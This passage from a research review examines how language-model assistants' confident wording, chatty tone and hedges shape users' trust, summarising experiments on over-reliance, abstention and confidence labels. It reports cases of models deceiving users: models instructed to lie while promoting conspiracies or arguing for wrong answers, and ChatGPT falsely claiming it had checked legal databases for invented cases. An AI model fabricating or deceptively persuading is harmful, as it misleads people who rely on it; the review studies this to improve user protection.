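GPT-4o hedged in most of its Japanese answers, but the bilingual participants relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English. This is reasonable in a language whose speakers hedge by habit, because a hedge that appears in most answers gives little information about any one of them. A developer who tested an assistant's hedges only on English speakers would overestimate their effect on Japanese speakers.

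The formula assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often when the wording is the same. That had to be true in this experiment, but a user who sees the whole answer may reject an absurd one. The percentages also cover only strongly worded answers. GPT-4o gave fewer of these in Japanese than in German or Mandarin, so the languages may rank differently by risk across all its answers.

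An assistant can seem sure without writing "definitely". Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely even more on plain statements, such as "The answer is", than on ones with intensifiers. Users also mostly get plain statements, as Zhou's team found with chat models from 2023.

### The confidence people expect of machines

A plain statement may sound surer from a machine than from a person. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on this. In the first, 113 people watched a robot and another person silently decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated the robot's or the person's confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers had generated both sets of choices from the same earlier participant's results, so that the robot and the person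 were equally accurate and fast.

The observers nevertheless thought the robot was more confident. The same happened in three of the four later experiments that compared ratings of people and machines, and the fifth row below shows the exception:

| What participants watched | Rating of the machine | Rating of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and person finding the pattern | 54 | 46 |
| The same, with fast and regular answers from both | 64 | 52 |
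| The same, with a "computer algorithm" instead of a robot | 57 | 48 |
| Algorithm and person comparing the populations of two countries | 63 | 59 |
| Algorithm and person naming the emotion on a face | 70 | 70 |

Observers rated the robot or person as more confident when an answer came faster, and speed affected ratings of the robot more. When people answer questions from memory, a quick answer is often a sign that they are right. An assistant's speed depends largely on the size of the model, the hardware and how much reasoning it writes before answering, so it may produce a guess as quickly as a fact. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that systems could detect and flag answers that come quickly enough to mislead users.

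The observers could also see the images, and they gave higher ratings when a choice was right. They gave lower ratings when the robot or person missed the pattern in an easy image than in a hard one. The observers seem to have assumed that anyone who gets an easy question wrong will sense the mistake. This assumption may be wrong for an AI assistant, which can be highly confident in an answer that any expert would know to be wrong.

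To test whether believing an algorithm is accurate makes it seem more confident, researchers had 57 people watch two algorithms, with feedback after each choice. One was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. They then made both right 65% of the time and stopped giving feedback. Participants rated the formerly better algorithm as more confident (59 versus 55).

A belief about accuracy can raise perceived confidence, but it may not explain the whole difference between machines and people. A gap of 25 percentage points in accuracy produced a gap of only 4 points in perceived confidence, whereas the robot in the first experiment had an advantage of more than 8 points, although nothing in its behaviour suggested that it was better. People may have already believed very strongly that machines are good at finding patterns. They may also think that a machine calculates its answer and so has no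 reason to doubt it.

The result for emotions fits the idea that prior beliefs matter, since many people doubt that a machine can read a face. Participants also rated whichever they watched second as more confident, whether that was the algorithm (71 compared with 67) or the person (73 compared with 69). Some said afterwards that the other person's choices had surprised them, so seeing human errors may have improved their opinion of the machine. A belief that humans are better at recognising emotions should have made the person seem surer overall, but Colombatto and Fleming think a general tendency to see machines as confident may have offset it.

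People were also more likely to follow the algorithm's advice in another experiment, where 52 participants first searched for the pattern themselves and then saw an adviser's choice. Overall, they switched about 30% of the time when that choice differed from their own. Participants weren't asked how confident the adviser seemed. They may have followed the algorithm because they thought it was more accurate, whether or not they also thought it was more confident.

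None of these machines wrote text, so applying the results to assistants takes some guesswork. The difference between machine and person was largest when participants began watching, and it shrank but didn't disappear as they saw more choices. If the same is true of assistants, new users are the most likely to take a plain answer as a confident one.

### A conversational manner

A conversational tone can also make people trust an assistant more, even though it has little to do with certainty. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people use an AI assistant that gave false information, with more conversational replies for some participants than for others. People trusted the more conversational version more, apparently because it made them less likely to think of machines as mechanical and unable to make subjective judgments or recognize emotion.

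*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which participants believed they were testing a new health assistant. Each sent it one question from a list. People found the conversational version more credible, even with false claims such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

The experiment also compared four ways of dealing with verification:

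- no verification option
- a small icon warning that the information may be incorrect
- a button that participants could click to check the information
- a button that they had to click before continuing

The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, which nearly half did when clicking was optional. Those who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, but that can't explain the drop among people who had to click. All the answers in the experiment were false, so any loss of trust was an improvement. To find out whether the button helps people tell true answers from false ones, researchers would have to include true answers and check whether people still trusted them.

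Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin report in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* that politeness made people less susceptible to an AI's false statements during a difficult quiz. This doesn't necessarily contradict Liao and Sundar, because an assistant can be polite without being chatty. A polite assistant may, for example, leave users more room to disagree.

Newer models can also make a good impression while misleading people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it.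 They may have enjoyed hearing support for something they half believed. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one of them, GPT-5.2, refused almost every time. But a user can't tell from her good impression of an assistant whether it has been given such an instruction.

### After a confident error

Users of assistants, like the people who heard witnesses and advisers, can lose trust in a source that is confidently wrong. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) found that as few as five answers with misleading confidence reduced users' trust in an AI system, especially when the system was confident and wrong. Trust stayed lower in later interactions, users worked less well with the system, and its good answers had less influence.

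The loss of trust was partly specific to the type of question on which the system's confidence had been misleading. The researchers also tried to predict users' trust with several statistical models, and those that could account for earlier interactions did best. People seem to judge a system by its history, not only by its latest answer.

A user's impression of how confident an assistant is can be out of date. In Colombatto and Fleming's experiment with two algorithms, participants still rated the one with the better record as more confident after both had become equally accurate. Companies often change the models behind their assistants, so someone who gave up on an assistant in 2023 because it invented references may now ignore correct answers, and someone who has had good results with one version may trust the next too quickly.

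An assistant with a uniform tone makes it harder for users to learn which answers to trust. If it hedged its doubtful answers, a user who found an error could decide to check the hedged ones. If every answer sounds the same, she can only trust all of them less or try to work out which kinds of question the assistant is likely to get wrong.

### Do the usual ways of judging a source still work?

The philosopher P.D. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, asks how a reader should decide whether to believe a chatbot. He considers five methods that people use with other sources, and argues that each of them fails or becomes much weaker:

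| Method | Why it works with people | Magnus's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting an authority | An established source knows the subject and means what it says | A chatbot has no beliefs and no concern for truth |
| Judging the style | People usually learn a subject's language along with its facts | A chatbot can reproduce the language without the facts |
| Judging whether the claim is plausible | A plausible claim that someone sincerely makes is often true | A chatbot gives no warning when it is guessing, so this method can only rule out absurd claims |
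| Testing the source on things one already knows | Its knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the reader's does | A chatbot's reliability can change suddenly from one topic or wording to the next |
| Comparing several sources | They are unlikely to share an error | Several chatbot answers are little better than one, and a reader who consults other sources may not need the chatbot |

The experiments support much of what Magnus says about style. Readers of the models' default explanations did only slightly better than chance, and longer text convinced them more easily. But he goes too far when he writes that a chatbot's expressions of timidity or confidence are set independently of its claims. In tests by Zhou's team, hedged answers were wrong more often than firm ones, and the percentages that Meyer's team asked for separated right answers from wrong ones very well. An assistant's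 usual manner is still a poor guide to whether it is right, but a user can get a better one by asking for a percentage.

People can sometimes rule out a claim because it is implausible. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an idea from a handful of philosophy papers, one reply said it was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can tell from the thesis's name that this is wrong. But people don't always judge plausibility strictly. In the ginger experiment, a friendlier manner made even the assistant's absurd claims more credible. People who know little about a subject may also misjudge which claims to reject, as Steyvers and colleagues' participants did when they replaced the models' answers with worse ones.

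The same thesis shows why testing a chatbot on familiar topics can mislead. ChatGPT could give a good account of a related and much-discussed argument, then go badly wrong about the thesis itself. If ChatGPT had been a person, a reader who knew the first topic would have had good reason to trust it on the second. Dhuliawala and colleagues' results suggest that users can adjust their trust to the type of question, but they first have to recognise the types. Obscurity is a useful clue, since models are prone to errors about facts that rarely appear in their training text. Users can often guess whether thousands of pages mention something or only a few.

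Magnus is too pessimistic about comparing answers. He cites two lawyers who were fined in 2023 for submitting court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had found them in legal databases, which it had no means of searching. But asking again in a new conversation is a better test than asking for reassurance in the same one, where the first answer affects the next. In the test of leading models described earlier, checking two answers for consistency removed most of Gemini 3 Pro's errors but few of its right answers. Users still need a different source to catch errors that a model makes every time.

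Magnus's argument about authority is more fundamental. He compares a chatbot to a chess program that has learned from everything people write about chess, including gossip about players. It might play well, but sometimes it would make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer, because it has no separate model of the board. One objection comes from researchers who trained a language model on records of the board game Othello and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that this model was trained only on game records, whereas in a chatbot any such representation would be a small part of a model of all discourse, and other text could interfere with it.

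This gives users a reason to expect some errors but no way to estimate how many. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people rely on it because they know how well it works. Magnus himself believes a shop's website when it lists an item as out of stock. His better objection is that users don't have comparable knowledge about chatbots. A measured error rate applies to one model, on one kind of question, asked in one way, and may no longer hold after the next update.

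Magnus was writing about chatbots that mostly answered from what they had learned in training. Many assistants now search the web and link to the pages they use. A user who opens a link can judge the page by who wrote it and what else they have written. Links also weaken Magnus's point that someone who consults other sources doesn't need a chatbot, since the chatbot may have found the right source faster than she could. But links don't help users who never open them, and only about half of Liao and Sundar's participants clicked a button when they had the choice.

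## What confident wrong answers do to people's decisions

Someone who believes a wrong answer may still not act on it. She may look it up, trust her own memory instead or leave the question open. To find out how wrong answers affect decisions, researchers compare people with and without an assistant on questions the assistant is known to get wrong.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It briefly explained each answer and presented the wrong ones confidently.

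People consulted the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Worked alone | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

The figure of 79.8% exaggerates the assistant's influence, because many people would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. The fall in puzzles solved, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure. It also covers puzzles on which people never consulted the assistant. If they did as well on those as people working alone, the loss on the 52.8% of puzzles where they did consult it was

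$$\frac{45.8-31.5}{0.528}\approx 27 \text{ percentage points}$$

People adopted about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they read, and roughly 27 of the 100 kept them from finding a solution they would otherwise have found.

Participants with the assistant were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77% compared with 65% for those without it. Their confidence was not significantly lower when the assistant had been wrong more often.

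In a second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the assistant, the time limit cut the share of puzzles solved from 47% to 33%. Under the time limit, people who regularly used the assistant solved 71% of puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. People followed wrong answers about as often with the time limit (72%) as without it (75%).

A third experiment tested whether money and feedback would make 450 people more careful. Some earned $0.20 and a chance at a $20 prize for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

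| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong answers rejected, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Puzzles solved without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People given financial incentives and feedback rejected twice as many wrong answers as people without them, and did not become more suspicious of right ones. Wrong answers from the assistant still lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points compared with working alone. The drop was only 12 points for the others, who got fewer answers right when working alone and so had less room to fall. The researchers tested incentives and feedback only together, so either could have caused the improvement.

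Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an assistant's answers with minimal scrutiny. They count a case as surrender when a person consults the assistant and follows its wrong answer. But this measure doesn't show how much the person scrutinized the answer, since someone can study a faulty explanation carefully and still find it convincing.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

People got no credit for admitting ignorance on the puzzles. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could always decline to answer. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash,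 would invent an answer, and it was wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment, people abstained on 36% of the questions without the model and on 6% when they could consult it. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across all the groups with no money at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. In one experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the average rose from 30 without AI to 76 with it.

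The share of correct answers fell by about 18 percentage points, so people must have given up some answers that they knew or would have guessed correctly. If the model's wrong answers had only replaced "I don't know", that share would have stayed the same.

In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they abstained. The table shows the two experiments that reminded these participants of the rule at every question:

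| | Abstained without AI | Abstained with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice on request:** no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| **Advice shown automatically:** no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When money was at stake, people who could ask the AI for advice did so on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't, and gave more correct answers. But they still abstained far less than people without AI. At these rates, a person with the model gets about 76% of the questions wrong and loses 36 cents on the six questions, while a person without it loses about 3 cents.

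These experiments show that people rarely recognise an invented answer on a subject they know little about. They don't show how often assistants mislead people, or whether people would be better off without an assistant, because the researchers chose the questions to make the model fail. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but often answered the others correctly.

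Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following such bad advice can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know the advice was bad. Someone whose assistant is usually right about films has good reason to believe it about a turtle. As with Koriat's misleading questions, a rule that generally works will fail on questions a researcher chose because it fails on them. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that abstention might not fall as far if the advice were usually correct.

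### Is the confident tone to blame?

Neither team varied how sure the assistant sounded, so their results show the effect of receiving a wrong answer, whatever its tone. Several other things could explain why people followed it:

- **General trust in AI.** In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer.
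- **Convenience.** Typing in an answer that is already on the screen is easier than solving a puzzle or trying to remember a film. Money made people ask for advice less often, which suggests that some of them had been saving effort.
- **Lack of knowledge.** People who have no idea what colour the turtle is have nothing to set against the model's answer.
- **The reasons given.** Shaw and Nave's assistant explained its answers, and a plausible explanation can persuade without sounding especially sure.

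*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much an assistant's reasons affect whether people believe a wrong answer. In one of its four experiments, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice on five of them. The last of the five was the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Students changed their minds in 42% of cases when a language model argued for a wrong answer in conversation, but in only 17% when they just saw a message stating that the wrong answer was correct.

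The short message expressed no doubt but gave no reasons, and it was much less persuasive than a conversation. The instructions may partly explain the difference, because they described the message as coming from "an experimental AI assistant" and the conversation partner as "an advisor". Lack of knowledge also made students easier to persuade. When the advice contradicted a student's answer, each additional ten points of initial confidence lowered the odds of persuasion by about a quarter.

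When experiments by Steyvers's and Rathi's teams varied the wording of answers, people relied more on the ones that sounded sure. But these experiments don't show how many fewer wrong answers people would have adopted in Shaw and Nave's puzzles if those answers had been hedged. To measure that, researchers would have to repeat the puzzles with the same wrong answers and reasons, but with hedges added.

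### How an assistant's confidence affects the user's own

When a person adopts an assistant's answer and says she is 76% sure of it, that figure may reflect her trust in the assistant more than her confidence in her own judgment. To find out whether that confidence has changed, researchers have to measure it separately.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people in the United States judge from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 profiles alone, 40 with an AI system and 40 alone again. When working with the system, they gave their own judgment and confidence for each profile before seeing the system's, so its confidence could affect only their answers on later profiles. The system was a statistical model, not a chatbot, and displayed its confidence as a percentage. It was right on 80% of the profiles, and its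 confidence averaged 80.4%.

During the middle stage, participants' average confidence moved about 0.4 standard deviations closer to 80.4%. When they worked alone again in the last stage, it was still about 0.3 standard deviations closer than at the start. Among people who learned after each profile whether they had been right, the change was smaller and was no longer statistically clear in the last stage.

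Participants were right about 64% of the time when judging on their own, and their accuracy didn't change. For someone with that accuracy, going from 70% to 75% confidence widens the gap between confidence and accuracy from 6 points to 11, while going from 55% to 60% narrows it from 9 points to 4. NUS Computing's own account, *When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us* (2025), reports that overconfident people who worked with a very confident system often became even more confident, while underconfident people sometimes reached a more realistic level.

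Everyone in this experiment worked with the AI system in the middle stage, so practice might explain part of the change. Li and colleagues argue against a learning effect because accuracy stayed the same, but people can become more confident at a familiar task without getting better at it. The smaller change among people who received feedback fits either explanation.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) found a weaker effect with written advice. In the study, 300 people planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. About half, chosen at random, received advice from GPT-4 on the second and third events. These people became more confident in the AI. On average, they were no more confident in themselves than people without advice, although their self-confidence depended slightly less on how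 confident they had been before the task. When they planned the last event alone, the earlier advice had no detectable effect on their self-confidence.

This could be because Li and colleagues' participants saw a confidence percentage 40 times, while Colombatto and colleagues' participants saw two pieces of advice that stated no confidence. The studies suggest that users can take on a system's stated confidence, but not that every conversation with an assistant makes people surer of their own abilities.

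The planning experiment also tested whether people notice what an assistant leaves out. The researchers removed three important steps from each piece of advice. People who received the advice included 18% of the removed steps in their plans, compared with 25% for people who didn't. The advice still improved the plans overall. Plans made with it covered 56% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 44% for plans made without it. Readers can't tell from a neat list that a step is missing, so they may stop looking for it.

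### How often people check

People report more caution about checking than the experiments suggest. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of survey participants said they always verify factual content from chatbots, and 52% said they always verify numbers. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people reported checking only moderately, and on average neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume answers are accurate unless proven otherwise.

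*The Decision to Verify* (2026) counted how often participants in an experiment opened sources outside the AI system while answering six questions. The two largest groups were the 82 people who did so for all six questions and the 63 who never did. Checking seems to depend more on the person than on the question. That is a poor way to catch errors if most answers are right and a few are badly wrong. But one respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) often opened the links when the task was consequential. Another complained that having to check seemed to defeat the purpose of AI.

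*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes between users who ask what a claim is based on and users who dispute it in real conversations. Similar features of the assistant's answers accompanied both behaviours, but users repeated the two behaviours in different patterns, so counting all sceptical replies together would hide what users wanted. Such counts also can't show how often people check answers, because some may search in another window. A user who stops asking may be satisfied or may have given up.

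Users let many errors pass without comment. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of them contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author, and users didn't always notice them. Twice, a user choosing between answers picked the one with the most mistakes. But an expert on Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up. Twelve responses are far too few to estimate how often assistants are wrong, but they show why users who aren't experts might have no reason to object.

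### If errors become rarer

The number of errors that people adopt depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how often they follow it when it is:

$$\text{adopted errors}=N\times e\times f$$

Suppose people follow 80% of an AI assistant's wrong answers, as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, 1,000 answers contain 100 errors, and people adopt about 80 of them. If it is right 99% of the time, there are 10 errors, and people adopt about 8.

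People may check less if errors become rarer. The table shows what this would do to two invented groups of users:

| | Adopted errors per 1,000 answers at 90% accuracy | Adopted errors per 1,000 answers at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Careless users, who go from following 80% of wrong answers to following all of them | 80 | 10 |
| Careful users, who go from following 5% of wrong answers to following 80% | 5 | 8 |

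When an assistant becomes more accurate and people check it less, they act on more wrong answers overall only if the share of wrong answers they follow (f) rises by a larger factor than the error rate (e) falls. Careless users can't undo a tenfold improvement in accuracy, because they already follow most wrong answers and f can't rise tenfold. Careful users follow so few that their f could rise by more than that. An organisation whose staff check every answer thoroughly therefore has the most to lose if a more accurate assistant makes them relax.

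Jones and colleagues found some evidence that a good record makes people less careful. In their first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each of five conversations with a language model. When the model had been right in all of the first four, 96% of participants accepted a false answer in the fifth, compared with 71% when it had been right in two of the four. The groups had only 24 and 21 people, and participants had been very unsure about the last question. The researchers had also instructed the model to argue for the false answer, so it may have been more persuasive than an assistant that gives a wrong answer by mistake.

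When students weren't told whether the model's answers were right, its record made no clear difference to how often it persuaded them. In the experiment that ended with the answers they were surest of, a model that had been wrong all four times persuaded 48% of students, and one that had always been right persuaded 38%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. People who never learn about an assistant's errors probably won't become less careful as it improves or more careful if it gets worse.

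A more accurate assistant could also lead people to ask more questions. Ten times as many questions at 99% accuracy would produce about 80 adopted errors again, although people would also get many more right answers. On Shaw and Nave's puzzles, having the assistant added 25.2 percentage points when it was right and subtracted 14.3 when it was wrong. If a is the share of puzzles it gets right, it helps on average when

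$$25.2\,a>14.3\,(1-a)$$

This is true whenever a is above about 36%, so even a fairly unreliable assistant would have helped these people on average. But all errors count equally in this calculation. Outside a laboratory, the harm from one wrong answer about a drug dose can outweigh the benefit of a hundred right answers about recipes.

### Two documented cases

In 2023, a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing invented cases. The lawyers were representing a passenger who was suing the airline Avianca, and one of them, Steven Schwartz, had used ChatGPT for his research. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find several of the cases and the court asked for copies, he submitted text that ChatGPT had also invented.

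Schwartz told the court that he had thought of ChatGPT as a kind of search engine and hadn't realised it could make up cases. His firm's legal database gave him only limited access to federal decisions. The invented cases came with names, dates and quotations. ChatGPT's assurance that they were real probably contributed to his mistake, but so did his false belief about how it worked and the lack of a convenient way to check. He also kept relying on it after the other side had given him a strong reason to doubt the cases.

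ChatGPT may have contributed to a poisoning that three doctors described in 2025 in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet had consulted ChatGPT, then replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He came to a hospital believing that his neighbour was poisoning him, and the doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning. When they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide. It said that the context mattered, but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for other purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have misapplied an answer to a different question. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had recommended bromide as food, how sure it had sounded, or whether he had ignored a warning.

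## Which ways of showing uncertainty help users

An assistant could keep users from acting on its mistakes by showing doubt about the answers most likely to be wrong. Such warnings help if users accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting many right ones. Companies may hesitate to add them because people tend to follow confident advisers and might stop using an assistant that sounds unsure.

### Do people dislike uncertain advice?

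People may dislike an unsure adviser without disliking uncertain advice. An adviser who gives the Chicago Cubs a 57% chance of winning may be quite sure of that figure, while another may predict that the Cubs will win but say he isn't sure. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) tested reactions to both kinds of uncertainty in 11 studies with 4,806 people.

In six of the studies, participants predicted that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more for correct predictions. The researchers took their advice from betting markets, so it was always good. An economist's blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), quotes the results for different wordings:

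| Wording | How people rated it |
|---|---|
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Better than "The Cubs will win" |
| "I am 57% confident that the Cubs will win" | About the same as "The Cubs will win" |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Worse than "The Cubs will win" |
| "I am not sure, but…" | Worse than the same advice from a confident adviser |

Participants were just as likely to follow uncertain advice as certain advice. More than 80% chose an adviser who gave approximate chances over one who only named the winner.

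The economist finds it odd that anyone would prefer a 95% chance to a certainty, and suggests that completely certain predictions may lack credibility. Nobody can know who will win a baseball game, so an adviser who claims to know looks careless. People may welcome a percentage less when someone could look up the answer, such as the year a post office opened.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later studied numerical forecasts that came with a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true figure. In all but one of their studies, the interval made people more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

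People also accept some uncertainty about facts. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text, for example, gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people. One group saw only the estimate. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. The average ratings across all three topics were:

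| | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Across five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, showing uncertainty about a number reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. In one experiment, giving a numerical range did not significantly reduce trust in the number or the writers. A verbal statement of uncertainty reduced trust in the number by three quarters of a standard deviation. It also slightly reduced trust in the writers, but that effect did not reappear in a second experiment.

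A range may do less harm because it shows how small the uncertainty is. The unemployment range extends only about 5% either way, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to guess how much. But halving or doubling the range in the second experiment did not clearly change how uncertain readers thought the number was, so they seem to notice that there is a range more than they notice its width.

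These results should reassure a company that fears losing users, but they don't show that showing uncertainty protects users. Adding a range to a wrong figure doesn't help people if they trust the figure as much as they did without it.

### Hedges in the answer

Saying "I am not sure, but" lowered the ratings of human advisers, but similar hedges can help people use an AI system. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model. People who saw hedges relied less on wrong answers and gave more correct answers themselves, particularly when the hedges were in the first person. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) note in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that impersonal wording such as "there is an uncertainty, but" worked less well.

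"There is uncertainty" could mean that nobody knows the answer, while "I'm not sure" suggests that someone else might know. First-person wording may also make any claim sound more like a personal opinion. *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) reports that impersonal wording makes even certainty more convincing. Microsoft's guide for designers, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, recommends first-person hedges but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, so designers should test them with their own users.

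Small changes in wording can have large effects. Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on an AI's answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
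| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, so there were probably about 25 judgments per phrase, and the order of the middle phrases could easily change in a larger test. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. If a hedge makes almost everyone reject an answer, adding it to a right answer means that almost everyone will reject correct information.

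*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compares the effects of hedging wrong answers with those of hedging right ones. In the study's puzzle, a person who can see the finished pattern tells an AI model which piece to place, for example "the pink spiral piece". The model chooses from 24 similar pieces, which the person can't see. The researchers showed recordings of these conversations to 210 people, who decided whether they would accept the model's latest move. The model had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time.

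| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges when the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the model's board | 65% | 30% |

For the third row, the researchers used their knowledge of the correct pieces to put hedges on about half of the wrong moves. People who saw these hedges decided about as well as people who could see the board. No real assistant could place hedges this way, because it would have to know which of its answers were wrong.

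The hedges in the fourth row were based on the model's own uncertainty, measured by how widely it spread its stated probabilities across the pieces. Of the 42 moves that received a hedge, 29 were wrong and 13 were right. Compared with the description alone, the hedge lowered acceptance of the wrong moves from 57% to 41% and of the right moves from 87% to 49%. Someone who judged all 42 would therefore reject about five more wrong moves and about five more right ones. People also accepted the wrong moves that had no hedge slightly more often than they did with the description alone (62% compared with 56%). They may have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance, but the difference could be due to chance.

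A precise description helped even without a hedge, and it did not make people reject more correct moves. The original messages often repeated the person's vague instruction, so they gave her nothing to compare with the piece she had in mind. The model could also avoid a mistake by asking her which piece she means. When the researchers replayed the instructions with images of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification 3.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 6.2% and GPT-5 16.7%. GPT-5 asked about twice as often on instructions where the original model had chosen the wrong piece. The researchers did not test whether such questions improve people's decisions.

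### Confidence labels and percentages

A confidence label appears beside an answer, so the assistant's wording can stay the same. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested labels with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers, saw advice from a simulated AI system, and could then change their answer. The advice was right for ten of the puzzles. Each piece of advice had a label describing the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident.

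The researchers called a label calibrated if it was high on correct advice or low on wrong advice, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true. In this report's terms, that is closer to discrimination than to calibration. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on puzzles with miscalibrated ones.

The next table compares the odds of a harmful response to advice with the odds of a helpful one. Above 1, the harmful response was more common:

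| | Low label | Medium label | High label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice, after a right first answer:** giving up the right answer compared with keeping it | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| **Right advice, after a wrong first answer:** staying wrong compared with accepting the advice | 5.96 | 1.44 | 0.53 |

High-confidence labels made people more likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice, but most still kept their own answer. Low-confidence labels on right advice had a larger effect. People who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it when they saw these labels.

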